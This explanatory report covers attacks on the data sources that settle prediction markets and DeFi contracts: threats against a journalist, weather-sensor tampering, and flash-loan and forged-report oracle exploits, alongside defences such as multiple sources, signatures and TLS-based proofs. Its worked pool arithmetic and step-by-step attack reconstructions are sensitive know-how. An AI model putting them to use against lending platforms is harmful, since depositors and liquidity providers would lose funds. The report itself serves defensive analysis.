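Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel on a particular day. Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, quotes its rules, which excluded intercepted missiles even if they landed in Israel and caused damage. Bettors who had chosen "no" therefore needed an explosion that day to have come from the remains of an interception. Their one piece of evidence was that the Israeli military's daily report did not mention any missile strike.

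The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) calculated that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March. Bettors wagered another $7 million over the following days, while UMA's token holders debated how the market should resolve. Fabian puts the total at more than $14 million. The figures may measure different things, since a claim can change hands several times.

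The first emails politely asked Fabian to correct his article. Then people circulated a fabricated screenshot in which he appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted and to promise a correction. A journalist at another outlet also asked him to change the report, on behalf of an acquaintance who turned out to have bet on the market. The acquaintance had offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

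Shortly after midnight on 15 March, a man calling himself Haim began sending Fabian threats. He wrote that if Fabian made his group lose $900,000, they would spend at least as much "to finish you", and he mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings. He also wrote that Fabian could instead change the article and "end this with money in your pocket". Fabian told the Post that he had considered giving in, because the detail hardly mattered to him, but realised that the bettors would come back with other demands. He went to the police and published the story. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

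The Post reviewed some of the messages, so Fabian's word is not the only evidence of the threats. It is not publicly known who sent them. The report he refused to change appears to be right. Fabian cites the size of the blast and says the military confirmed to him that a warhead had landed, although a military spokesperson told the Post that there was no further information. He said he would not normally follow up on such a minor explosion.

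The edited map apparently triggered automatic settlement in November, but a change to the article would not have. Unlike the Paris bets, which depended on a record, this bet depended on an event, so the voters could weigh Fabian's post against the footage and the military's silence. The fabricated screenshot might have influenced them without his cooperation. On 16 March the market was still open, and its prices strongly favoured "yes".

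### What each route requires

Someone who tampers with an instrument needs access to it but doesn't need anyone's help, so there is no one to refuse a bribe or report it to the police. The sensor still leaves a record of its readings, and in Paris the shape of the jump in those readings revealed the tampering.

An insider already has access, and a false entry carries the institution's authority as soon as it appears. But few people can make such an entry, so the insider is easier to identify. The institute removed the researcher's name within three days of the edit, while the investigators in Paris had to start with anonymous accounts and an open-ended list of suspects.

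Anyone with a phone can put pressure on a reporter, from any country and under a false name, but the reporter can then reveal the attempt. Fabian kept the messages, showed them to the Post and gave evidence to the police, which is why more is known about this attempt than about the other two cases. If he had taken the money, the public might never have learned of the attempt.

Unlike the river contractor in the earlier model, a bettor posts no bond, so a bettor who corrupts the source risks only the stake and whatever the courts later impose. In Paris, one stake was $119. Once the market has paid and will not reverse the result, the winnings cannot be recovered unless the authorities can identify the person, even if the tampering is certain to be detected.

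The sum at stake can also grow after the event. Fabian's report concerned a market with about $200,000 in it on the first evening and more than $7 million within a week. A source that seems too minor to need protection when a market opens may be worth attacking by the time it closes. Very low prices, like those in Paris and Myrnohrad, can also make an attack more attractive, because a false report pays the most per dollar staked when nearly everyone considers the opposite outcome settled.

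### Safeguards at the source

The table gives estimates of whether each safeguard would have prevented the false result in Paris, prevented the one in Myrnohrad, or removed the reason to threaten Fabian. The Paris estimates assume that somebody tampered with the sensor.

| Safeguard | Paris station | War map | Fabian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent sources | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| Comparison with nearby readings | Yes, if a mismatch stops payment | Not applicable | Not applicable |
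| Waiting for a final version | No, the rules already required it | Yes, if someone reviews it | No |
| Backup for an unavailable source | No | No | No |
| A source unaware of the bet | No | Unclear | No |

If the Paris market had used the median reading from three stations, the jump at the airport would not have decided the outcome. The stations would have to be far enough apart that one person could not easily reach two of them. Even without tampering, their readings would differ by a degree or more on some days, so the rules would have to define the temperature in Paris as the median.

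Requiring sources to agree makes a false "yes" harder to obtain, but it also makes a false "no" more likely. Requiring a second map to agree would probably have stopped the Myrnohrad payout. It would also delay payment for real advances that one mapmaker confirmed before the other, and it would help little if both relied on the same footage. In Fabian's case, anyone trying to change the outcome would have had to bribe or threaten more people. But if the military's daily report had been required to confirm the strike, the result would have been "no", which was wrong if Fabian was right.

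Comparing a reading with those from neighbouring stations is less demanding, because the other stations only have to show that something is wrong. Kennedy and colleagues describe how volunteers from Infoclimat, a French weather association, did this in April and reported both jumps to Météo-France. Hallali said he spotted the manipulation quickly because his firm certifies weather data for insurance policies at the airport. Yet the market was still using the same station on 14 April, eight days after the first jump, and its rules did not delay payment when a reading was suspicious. A contract could hold the money whenever a station's reading differs too much from its neighbours' readings, though this would sometimes delay an honest payout when the weather really is local.

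A contract that paid only on a war map marked as final would not have paid out on the false advance, because the institute removed it before its next working day began. A second person would have to approve the final version, since otherwise an insider who made a false entry could also mark the map as final.

The Paris rules already required final data, but the market still paid out on the suspicious readings. Changes made after the data was "finalized" no longer counted, but a meteorologist had not necessarily checked the figures by then. A waiting period would have had to be long. The press was reporting Météo-France's complaint by 23 April, 17 days after the first jump and eight days after the second.

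The backup for the war map didn't help because it applied only if the institute's map went offline, and that map stayed online while it was wrong. A backup can help with a false report only if it also takes effect when the two sources disagree. DeepState may also be unwilling to serve as a substitute, since Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports that the project's makers object to the use of their data for gambling.

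Polymarket replaced one weather station in Paris with another without adding a check. The rule in Struct's *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 18°C on April 19?* (2026) differs from the old one mainly in the name of the airport. By August, according to Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?* (2026), the rules also specified which table on the weather website counted. That settles which figure to use if the website shows two different ones, but both would still come from Le Bourget.

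Bettors need to know how a market will be settled, so the rules usually name the source, and anyone who wants to corrupt it can read them. This is true even when the source does not know about the bet. A weather official who has never heard of a wager has no reason to falsify a reading for it, but a bettor can still learn from the rules whose readings will settle the market. The Guardian reported that gamblers had discussed contacting the Institute for the Study of War, and that the institute, Fabian and Météo-France had no say in whether their reports would decide bets.

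A source that does not know about the money also has no reason to take precautions. Fabian did not understand why strangers cared about a blast in a forest until he saw from their profiles that they were bettors. The institute added its notes about unfinished maps only after the false edit. A contract's designers could ask a source for consent and pay for the extra checking, but judging by the stated views of the institute and DeepState, some of the best-informed sources would refuse.

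## Moving the market that a price is read from

Changing the recorded temperature in Paris would have required access to an airport weather station. But when a contract pays according to a market price, anyone with enough money can change that price by trading. The oracle then accurately reports the price at which people could trade at that moment, but the contract still pays out too much because that price was a poor guide to what the asset was worth.

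In the terms used earlier, such a record is authentic and true but doesn't serve its purpose. A lender wants to know how much it could get for the collateral if the borrower defaulted. The spot price, the market's current price, indicates only what the next small trade would cost. The two figures are close in a busy market but can be far apart in one with few traders, where a single buyer can widen the gap.

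### How a pool sets its price

Stock exchanges match buyers and sellers who name their own prices. Many exchanges on blockchains instead use an automated market maker, a smart contract that trades two tokens from a pool at a price set by a formula. Users called liquidity providers deposit the tokens and earn fees from the trades. The simplest version, as Qin, Zhou and colleagues, in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, describe it, keeps a product constant. If the pool holds x of one token and y of the other, then every trade must satisfy

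x · y = k.

Suppose a pool with no fees holds 1,000 ETH (ether) and 2,000,000 USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. Then k is 2,000,000,000. Anyone who takes out a little ETH must put in enough USDC to restore the product. For a very small trade, the price is y/x, or 2,000 USDC per ETH.

Now someone buys ETH with 500,000 USDC. The pool holds 2,500,000 USDC afterwards, so it must hold 2,000,000,000 / 2,500,000 = 800 ETH. The buyer receives 200 ETH at an average price of 2,500 USDC each, and the pool's new spot price is 2,500,000 / 800 = 3,125 USDC.

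The price in the pool has risen by 56%, while traders on other exchanges still pay about 2,000. The buyer paid 25% more than the pool's price before the trade. Traders call this difference slippage, and it grows with the size of the trade relative to the pool. The same purchase would barely change the price in a pool a hundred times as large.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, usually close such a gap quickly. They buy ETH elsewhere and sell it to the pool until the prices agree. Whoever pushed the price up has overpaid for ETH and loses what the arbitrageurs gain. Moving a price therefore normally costs money, and is profitable only if some other contract relies on the distorted price before the gap closes.

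### Lending against a distorted price

A lending contract that took its price from this pool would now value each ETH of collateral at 3,125 USDC, so it could lend more than the collateral would sell for elsewhere.

Lenders typically require collateral worth 125% to 150% of the loan, according to Qin and colleagues, but this doesn't protect them if a valuation is wrong by more than the margin. Liquidation doesn't help either, because once the price returns to normal, the collateral is worth less than the debt and nobody gains by repaying the debt to take it.

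*Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, describes a lender as exposed when moving a token's price costs less than the amount people can borrow against it. Both amounts change over time. A token that was safe to accept as collateral when thousands of people traded it may become dangerous after they lose interest, even if nobody changes the lending contract.

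### Loans that last for one transaction

Moving the price of a large pool takes a lot of money, which used to limit who could try it. Flash loans removed this obstacle. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction.

A single transaction can contain many operations, such as borrowing, trading on two exchanges and repaying. Either all of them take effect or none do, a property called atomicity. This protects the lender, as Mandin (2025) explains in *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*, a Bank of Canada staff paper. If the borrower hasn't repaid by the end, the whole transaction fails, including the original loan, and the borrower loses only the processing fee. The lender doesn't need to know who the borrower is or what they own.

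The developers of Marble, an Ethereum project, proposed flash loans in 2018. The lending service Aave made its first flash loan on 17 January 2020, for $33.10. By January 2025 Mandin had counted nearly 24 million flash loans on 11 blockchains, with a total value of more than $3 trillion. The total is large partly because the same money can be lent and repaid many times a day.

Mandin classified over 75% of flash loans as arbitrage, which brings prices on different exchanges closer together. Others finance liquidations or let borrowers swap one kind of collateral for another. Among attacks that use flash loans, Mandin found that price-oracle attacks were the most common.

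A flash loan carries no default risk for the lender. In an attack, the lender is repaid on time and the loss falls on the contract that accepted the distorted price, so the lender has no direct financial reason to turn attackers away. In Mandin's data, providers had earned over $90 million in fees, or about $60 million excluding known attacks.

The attacker also risks very little. If the proceeds of a flash-loan attack don't cover the loan, the transaction fails and the attacker loses only a processing fee, whereas the river contractor in the earlier model stood to lose a bond if the town detected tampering.

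A flash loan can distort a price only until the transaction ends, so it mainly threatens contracts that act on the spot price, and much less those that average prices over a longer period. Mandin took a similar precaution in the research, using each token's average price for the day because many of these markets are thin and volatile.

### bZx, February 2020

Attackers twice took money from bZx, a platform for lending and for trading with borrowed funds, within five weeks of Aave's first flash loan. Qin and colleagues reconstructed both attacks from blockchain records.

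On 15 February an attacker used bZx to place a trade on Uniswap, an automated market maker, that was far too large for the pool. The trade used mostly bZx lenders' money to buy a bitcoin-tracking token at about three times the market price. The attacker made 1,194 ETH, roughly $350,000, from the distorted price, while the lenders lost 2,331 ETH. Much of the difference went to arbitrageurs, who also profited from the distortion.

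bZx's own trade moved the price that day, so strictly speaking, no oracle gave it a false price. The trade left the attacker's account at bZx with debts larger than its assets. The code contained a check that should have stopped such a trade, but the contracts didn't invoke it properly.

In an attack three days later, the weak point was the price source. The lender took the price of sUSD, another dollar-tracking token, from an exchange on the blockchain. The attacker used a flash loan to make sUSD appear more valuable than it was, then borrowed ether against it. The attacker made a profit of 2,381 ETH, about $635,000, and paid a transaction fee of $118.79.

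Qin and colleagues explain that DeFi developers took prices from exchanges on the blockchain to avoid relying on a trusted third party. But the most recent trade sets an exchange's spot price, so a lender that uses that price relies on whoever made the trade.

### Mango Markets, October 2022

The attack on Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, used no flash loan. Users could borrow against the value of their whole account, including gains on trades they had not yet closed. The platform's oracle took the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, from three exchanges.

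On 11 October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg built up a large position in contracts whose value followed MNGO. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the price. The reported price rose more than tenfold in under an hour, and he used the position's paper gain as collateral to borrow and withdraw about $110 million in other tokens. When MNGO fell back, the collateral was worth far less than the debt. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under an agreement that MNGO's holders approved.

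Using prices from three exchanges did not protect Mango, because so few people traded MNGO that one buyer could move the price on all of them. The more serious error was in the lending rules, which let a trader withdraw the platform's deposits against a gain that nobody could have turned into cash. The US courts had to decide whether the trades were also a crime.

### Makina, January 2026

Almost six years after the bZx thefts, a new platform, Makina Finance, was still relying on a spot price. Makina runs investment pools in which users hold shares. Such a pool's contract prices a share by dividing the value of the pool's assets by the number of shares, so any error in the valuation carries over to the share price.

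On 20 January 2026 an attacker took about $4.13 million in an exploit of Makina Finance. *Analyzing the $4M Makina Finance Exploit*, by the security firm Verichains, reports that Makina's share-price oracle depended on the spot price in a pool on Curve, a blockchain exchange. The pool traded DUSD, a Makina token, against USDC. The attacker used a flash loan to distort the spot price, which raised the share price, and kept the difference. The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026) puts the flash loan at 280 million USDC, nearly 70 times the loss.

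Makina's contracts could get the price from another contract on the same blockchain, so there was no feeder to bribe and no message to forge. This removes several of the stages at which an oracle can fail, but the contract's only protection is then the depth of a single market.

Makina had undergone six audits, according to *MAKINA* (2026) by Rekt, a publication that covers cryptocurrency thefts. But the scope document from Cantina, a security firm, excluded losses from manipulated oracle prices or liquidity pools where a contract accepts deposits immediately and without a check. An audit is evidence only about what the auditors agreed to examine, and users who see the number of audits may never see the exclusions.

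Most of the money came back. Part of it had gone to a block builder, one of the parties that assemble transactions into blocks on Ethereum, and the builder returned 920 ETH and kept a 10% bounty. QuillAudits, another security firm, reports that Makina's users had received over $3.65 million by 26 January.

### Tectonic, August 2026

A much larger attack hit Tectonic, the largest lending platform on the Cronos blockchain, on 30 August 2026. Tectonic accepted its own token, TONIC, as collateral. The attacker drove TONIC's price up roughly a hundredfold in about 20 minutes and borrowed other assets against it. The Block's *Crypto.com-linked Cronos network halts after Tectonic exploit estimated at $75 million* (2026) noted the same day that the attack followed the pattern of Mango Markets.

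Early reports put the loans at $75 million, but Cronos's post-mortem put them at $120.4 million, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). TRM Labs found that only about $305,000 worth of TONIC was traded in the week before the attack, so the loans were almost 400 times that week's trading.

Tectonic let users borrow up to 20% of the value of their TONIC, so a loan could exceed the true value of its collateral only if the price were more than five times too high. That limit could not protect against a price a hundred times too high. A limit on total borrowing against TONIC would have mattered more. In the whole of August before the attack, users had posted about $26,000 of the token as collateral, so a fairly low limit would have inconvenienced almost nobody.

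Cronos's validators, the operators who approve new blocks, then stopped the network and restored it to its state before the attack, which blockchains are supposed to make very difficult. This reversed about $111.2 million of the borrowing, but $9.19 million had already moved to other networks and is still missing. The reversal also erased 1 hour and 54 minutes of transactions by everyone else on Cronos.

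According to the Cronos post-mortem, the team identified the attack after about 36 minutes, and the length of the erased history implies that the network ran for nearly two hours after the last block before the attack. This appears to contradict TRM Labs, which wrote that Cronos stopped within minutes.

### Nostra, September 2026

On 17 September 2026 Nostra, a lending platform on the Starknet blockchain, disclosed that one account had borrowed about $3.5 million against NSTR, Nostra's own token, at a manipulated price. Nostra had not published a post-mortem by 23 September. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reconstructs the events from the work of security firms and independent researchers, so some details are provisional.

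The attacker created a new NSTR pool with very little liquidity and distorted the price there. That price appears to have reached GeckoTerminal, a service that collects market prices, and from there Pragma, the oracle network that Nostra used. Pragma's system blended it with a correct quote from another source. One researcher calculated that the resulting price was about 8,306 times too high and that the NSTR backing the loan was really worth about $421.

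In the flight-delay example, taking the median of three reports kept a typing error from distorting the result. With only two reports, the median equals the mean, so one absurd figure can move it almost anywhere. An oracle with two sources can't determine which quote is wrong, but it could have withheld the price when they differed by a factor of thousands.

Nostra could also have caught the error without a better oracle. By outside estimates, all the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000, less than a sixth of what the account borrowed, so no deposit of the token could have been worth enough to support the loan.

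Responsibility for accepting the price is in dispute. Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. In March 2025, Nostra's oracle had already overstated the value of two other tokens roughly threefold. Nostra stopped lending against them and acknowledged that it had no backup price source.

### How much the attacks have cost

The most detailed long-run count, published by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger in the Journal of Financial Crime, covers attacks that use flash loans. *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises the results. Hall and Stieger found 72 such attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion, or 18% of the $6.568 billion that DeFi platforms lost in 254 attacks of all kinds.

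Hall and Stieger divided the flash-loan attacks into those that manipulate a price feed and those that exploit flaws in a program's logic. Price-feed manipulation accounted for 72% of the losses up to January 2022 and 45% after that, and logic flaws accounted for the rest.

A few very large thefts can produce a shift like this. The largest attack in the study took $197 million, and another took $181 million by exploiting a platform's voting system. These sums match the thefts from Euler Finance in March 2023 and Beanstalk in April 2022. Both were logic exploits in the later period, and together they account for 31% of all losses in the study. The shares did change, but this is weak evidence that attackers in general had lost interest in price feeds.

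The $1.211 billion is also not a total for oracle attacks. It includes the attack on Euler, where the flaw was in the platform's own accounting, and leaves out the one on Mango Markets, where the attacker distorted a price without a flash loan.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, treats price oracle manipulation and attacks that rely on flash loans as separate risks. Its list of the ten main risks to smart contracts ranks them third and fourth, behind faulty access controls and flaws in business logic. The ranking is a forecast for 2026, based on incidents in 2025 and a survey of practitioners. According to Zealynx, a security firm, the 2025 data cover 122 incidents with losses of roughly $905 million. That total includes all kinds of flaw, so it can't be compared directly with the flash-loan figure.

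The categories also overlap. OWASP's *SC03:2026* (2026) defines price oracle manipulation as any situation in which a contract relies on a price or valuation that an attacker can influence, directly or indirectly. Its description also covers outdated prices and badly configured oracles. Makina would fit both this category and the one for flash loans.

TRM Labs ranks the May 2025 theft from Cetus, a blockchain exchange, among the largest price-manipulation attacks on record. But the attacker relied on an arithmetic error in the exchange's code, and OWASP has a separate category for such errors. Cetus lost about $220 million, so reclassifying this theft would move a sum equal to about a quarter of the 2025 total.

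Drift Protocol, a trading platform, raises a similar problem. On 1 April 2026 attackers took about $285 million from it. They had invented a token and given it a false trading history at about $1, and Drift's oracles treated it as a real asset. TRM Labs regards other failures as critical, including that the attackers deceived people whose approval the platform's security depended on. It evidently leaves Drift out of its ranking of price-manipulation attacks. The table applies different definitions to Drift and the other three cases from 2026.

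| What counts as an oracle attack | Cases included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone distorts a market price with a flash loan | Makina | $4 million |
| Someone distorts a market price, however they finance it | Makina, Tectonic, Nostra | $128 million |
| An oracle accepts any false valuation, including that of an invented token | Makina, Tectonic, Nostra, Drift | $413 million |

The figures also depend on how a loss is defined. If the middle row counted only money that remained missing, it would fall from $128 million to about $13 million, assuming Nostra has recovered nothing.

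Counts of incidents are less sensitive to a few huge thefts. TRM Labs had recorded 32 price-manipulation attacks in 2026 by the time of its report on Tectonic, more than in any previous full year. They made up about one in eight hacks, compared with one in 17 in 2022, although their share of the stolen money had stayed flat. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that attackers are abandoning oracle manipulation, because Hall and Stieger's percentages are shares of the money lost to flash-loan attacks up to July 2024, while TRM Labs counts attacks with or without flash loans. Nostra would not appear even in an updated version of Hall and Stieger's study.

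All these figures also depend on somebody noticing and reporting attacks. More than 13% of the flash loans in the Bank of Canada data were ones that Mandin could not classify. On average, these were much larger than the loans used for arbitrage and closer in size to those used in known attacks. Mandin suspects that many of them were unreported attacks.

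## Forged reports and proofs of where data came from

Someone who can get a contract to accept a false report doesn't need to move prices by trading on real markets, unlike the attackers who drove up the prices of MNGO and TONIC. In July 2026 attackers used false price reports to take almost $33 million from two platforms, Bonzo Lend and Ostium, in less than a week.

### How a signature protects a report

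A digital signature lets a contract check who produced a message and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer keeps a very large secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can produce one that passes.

The Schnorr scheme, which Bitcoin supports, shows how this is possible. It uses an elliptic curve, a kind of curve with a rule for adding points, and a public starting point G on that curve. If the private key is x, the public key is X = xG, the sum of x copies of G. Computing X from x is quick, and the scheme is secure only if nobody can work backwards from X to x.

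To sign a message m, the signer picks a new secret random number r, computes R = rG, and then computes

e = hash(R, X, m) and s = r + ex.

The hash is a mathematical fingerprint of its inputs. The signature consists of R and s. To check it, the contract recomputes e and tests whether

sG = R + eX.

A genuine signature passes verification because sG = rG + exG. If someone changes a flight delay in the message from 3 minutes to 50, e changes and the old s no longer satisfies the equation. The random r hides the private key x, so publishing s does not reveal it.

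Some oracles publish their reports on the blockchain at regular intervals. With others, users fetch a signed report when they need one and submit it with their own transaction, which saves the cost of publishing prices that nobody uses. But those users may gain from submitting a false report, so the contract's security depends heavily on how it checks the reports it receives.

### What the receiving contract has to check

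| Check | What the contract must establish | What an error could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Enough approved signers signed the report | A report that no approved party signed |
| Value | The signature covers this figure, its subject and its unit | A genuine figure about something else, or one in the wrong unit |
| Time | The report describes the moment the contract asks about | A figure from before the event, or one dated in the future |
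| Freshness | The report is recent and nobody has already used it | An old report that happens to favour whoever delivers it |

Suppose a feeder for the flight-delay policy signs only the number 50. The signature is valid, but a passenger whose flight was on time could attach it to a claim, because nothing connects the number to a particular flight. The signed message should include the flight number, the date and the unit. Without the unit, a contract that measures delays in seconds would treat a 50-minute delay as 50 seconds and reject a valid claim.

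Freshness matters most for prices. Suppose ether trades at $2,000 at noon and $1,900 five minutes later, and an exchange accepts any signed price up to ten minutes old. A trader could sell to the exchange at the noon price and gain $100 per ether at its expense, although both reports were correct when the oracle signed them. A stricter age limit would prevent this, but it would also reject more honest reports when a busy network delays transactions.

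### Bonzo Lend

Bonzo Lend, a lending platform on the Hedera blockchain, took the price of the SAUCE token from Supra, an oracle provider. Late on 10 July 2026, US Eastern time, an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE, worth a few dollars, and submitted a report that overstated the token's price by a factor of roughly a trillion. The attacker then borrowed about $9.05 million in other tokens within seconds, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), which draws on Bonzo's preliminary incident report.

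The fault was in the verifier, the contract that checks signatures on Supra's reports. The attacker had not stolen a key or broken the cryptography. The verifier accepted this obviously invalid report even though none of Supra's signers had signed it, so requiring more signers would not have helped.

The false price lasted 45 minutes, until a genuine report replaced it, and Bonzo paused lending five minutes after that. In the meantime, a second account borrowed about $1 million. Its owner then contacted Bonzo and said they intended to return the money, so Bonzo left that sum out of its total.

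Bonzo wrote that it could describe the mechanism only because of Supra's fix and "the resulting ability to inspect the contract's behavior". This suggests Bonzo had been relying on a check it could not fully examine. According to QuillAudits, Supra's incident report confirmed that the repaired verifier checks its inputs more strictly.

Bonzo's contracts let a deposit worth a few dollars support a $9 million loan. Hedera said the contracts had worked as designed, but a design that rejected implausible prices might have prevented the loan even with the faulty verifier. Bonzo announced that it will reimburse users with the Hedera Foundation's support, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack*.

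### Ostium

Ostium, an exchange on the Arbitrum blockchain, lets people bet on the prices of assets without owning them. Winning traders receive their profits from a vault that other users fund. On 15 July 2026 an attacker submitted false reports of bitcoin's price to create artificial trading profits and took 23.75 million USDC from the vault.

The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) reports that Ostium, in a post-mortem published two weeks later, traced the theft to unauthorised access to the systems it runs outside the blockchain. The company found no evidence of a flaw in its smart contracts' logic, or that anyone had compromised the accounts that govern them. Traders' collateral was in separate contracts and was not directly affected, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026).

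On the day of the theft, the security firm Blockaid described the reports as authorised but "future-dated", according to The Block's *Ostium pauses trading after apparent $18 million vault exploit* (2026). If that is right, the reports passed the check on the signer, but a stricter check on the time might have stopped them. This is compatible with Ostium's account, because a contract can follow its specification exactly even if the specification omits a useful check. A time check would be only a partial defence, since it cannot detect a false price with a plausible date.

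According to Zellic's audit page *Ostium Labs*, Ostium takes prices from Chainlink for some assets and from its own price service for others. An exchange that runs such a service has to protect its servers as carefully as its contracts.

A valid signature shows that somebody used the signer's key, but the signer may not have intended it. One protection is to require signatures from several parties whose systems have separate operators. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, argues that if another platform, KelpDAO, had required two independent verifiers to agree before it suffered a theft, breaking into the systems of one would not have been enough to forge a message.

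### Why a secure web connection convinces only one party

A feeder's signature also doesn't show that the feeder copied the source correctly. Users of the early FlightDelay policy might be able to confirm that Oraclize had delivered a figure, but they couldn't conclude from this alone that FlightStats had published it.

The simplest solution would be for the source to sign its data. Most websites do not sign their pages, but nearly all use TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". When a browser connects, the website sends a certificate that vouches for the site's public key. The certificate is issued by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a web address. In current versions of TLS, the website also signs part of the opening exchange to show that it holds the matching private key.

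The browser and the website then agree on a set of secret keys that they both hold. The sender uses these keys to encrypt each message and to attach a tag, a short code calculated from the message and a key. If anyone changes the message on the way, the tag no longer matches.

A correct tag convinces the browser, but no one else, because only two parties have the keys and the browser knows that it did not write the message itself. A feeder that received a report of a 3-minute delay could change the 3 to 50, calculate a new tag and present the altered recording as genuine. The website's signature would not expose the change, because it covers only the opening exchange. Screenshots are even easier to fake, and bettors have used a fake one to attribute to Emanuel Fabian words that were not his.

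TLSNotary, DECO and Town Crier address forged reports in different ways, but each prevents the feeder from holding all the session keys while it could still change the website's answer.

### TLSNotary: a notary joins the connection

TLSNotary is an open-source project that adds a third party, the notary, to the feeder's side of the connection.

1. The feeder and the notary open the connection together. Each holds only a share of the session keys, and the website sees one ordinary visitor.
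2. The feeder requests a page. To encrypt the request, the two use secure multiparty computation, a technique for calculating with both shares without either party revealing its own.
3. The website sends its encrypted answer. The feeder commits to this answer, which means that it cannot later substitute another.
4. The notary releases its share of the keys. The feeder can now check the whole answer, but it's too late to forge a different one.
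5. The notary signs a record of the session. The feeder presents this signature along with the parts of the page it wants to reveal.

A key can be split because one share alone reveals nothing about it. If the key is a number from 0 to 99, one party can hold a random number in that range, and the other can hold the number that must be added to it to get the key, wrapping around from 99 to 0. Someone who sees only one of these numbers learns nothing about which of the hundred possible keys is right.

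The contract's users must trust the notary not to collude with the feeder. If the two combine their shares during the session, they can forge any answer, and the proof will look exactly like a genuine one. A feeder that runs its own notary therefore proves nothing to anyone else. To address this, Oraclize used a locked-down virtual machine at Amazon as the notary, so its customers had to trust Amazon and the software on that machine.

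TLSNotary is more useful for pages behind a login than for public pages. For a public page, the notary could look up the answer and sign it, and users would be trusting the same party. With a private page, such as an airline account, a passenger could use TLSNotary to show part of the account without giving the notary a password or revealing the rest.

The joint calculation is slow and requires the feeder and the notary to exchange far more data than an ordinary website visit would, so the method suits questions about events better than prices that change every second. The original design relied on features of TLS 1.0 and 1.1, which the main browsers stopped supporting in 2020, and its developers had to rebuild it for newer versions of TLS. A website can stop the proofs from working if it changes its security settings or blocks automated visitors.

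### DECO: a proof about the session

Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2020) introduced DECO, which also splits the keys between the feeder and a second party, called the verifier. The feeder again commits to the website's encrypted answer before it gets the verifier's share. DECO adds a way to prove a statement about the answer without revealing the answer.

It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the flight policy, the statement might be that the encrypted record has a correct tag and decrypts to a delay of more than 45 minutes for the insured flight. The feeder turns the decryption, the tag check and the comparison with 45 into a large set of equations, then proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The verifier learns that the delay was long enough, but not the passenger's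 name or the exact number of minutes.

The verifier checks the proof and signs the statement for the contract. The feeder cannot deceive an honest verifier about what the website sent, but the contract's users still have to trust the verifier. A dishonest one could give the feeder its share of the keys too early, or sign a false statement. The cryptography keeps the passenger's data private from the verifier, but it doesn't protect the insurer if the passenger and the verifier collude. Requiring several verifiers makes collusion harder, though the feeder then has to repeat the session with each one.

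Zhang, Maram and colleagues also warn that a genuine extract can mislead when taken out of context. An airport page may list dozens of flights, and a proof that the number 50 appears on it does not show which flight was 50 minutes late. The proof must cover enough of the page's structure to show what the number refers to, so a redesign of the website can make an existing proof program useless.

Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Maram and colleagues describe a variant in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the feeder and the website and keeps a copy. This avoids much of the joint calculation, but it relies on the additional assumption that the feeder cannot interfere with the connection between the verifier and the website.

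### Town Crier: a sealed area of a processor

Town Crier (Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2016) gives the keys to a program that its operator cannot alter, instead of dividing them between two parties. The program runs in an enclave, a sealed area that some Intel processors provide through a feature called SGX. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks even the operating system from accessing it.

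When the program starts, it generates a signing key that never leaves the enclave. The processor then produces an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running and which public key belongs to it. Users can check that the attested program matches the published code before they rely on the key.

A contract sends Town Crier a question, such as whether a flight was late. Its program opens its own TLS connection to the website, finds the answer and signs it. The operator's computer carries the encrypted traffic but never has the session keys, so it cannot change the answer. The contract only has to check one ordinary signature, so Town Crier needs much less computation than a lengthy joint calculation. Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues built several applications, including flight insurance that let customers encrypt their flight details so that only the enclave could read them.

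Users of Town Crier have to trust Intel, which designs the processor and certifies its attestations. They also have to trust that the program has no serious errors and that nobody has broken into the enclave. The operator can still delay an answer or switch off the machine, which could matter to a contract with a deadline.

Researchers have broken these enclaves more than once. In 2018 one team used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys that Intel's processors used for attestation. Someone with such a key could make an ordinary program look as if it were running in a genuine enclave. Intel issued updates, but in 2025 another group extracted an attestation key by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory, in an attack called WireTap. Intel considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of SGX's protection.

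That exclusion is more serious for an oracle than for many other uses. An oracle's operator may have the machine in its own building and stand to gain from a false report, whereas a company that rents a server in a large data centre may reasonably assume that the staff will not tamper with the hardware. Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues anticipated that an enclave might fail and proposed comparing answers from several enclaves, which helps if different people control the machines.

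### If the signatures themselves become unsafe

Ordinary oracle reports and all three of these methods depend on signatures that nobody can forge. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

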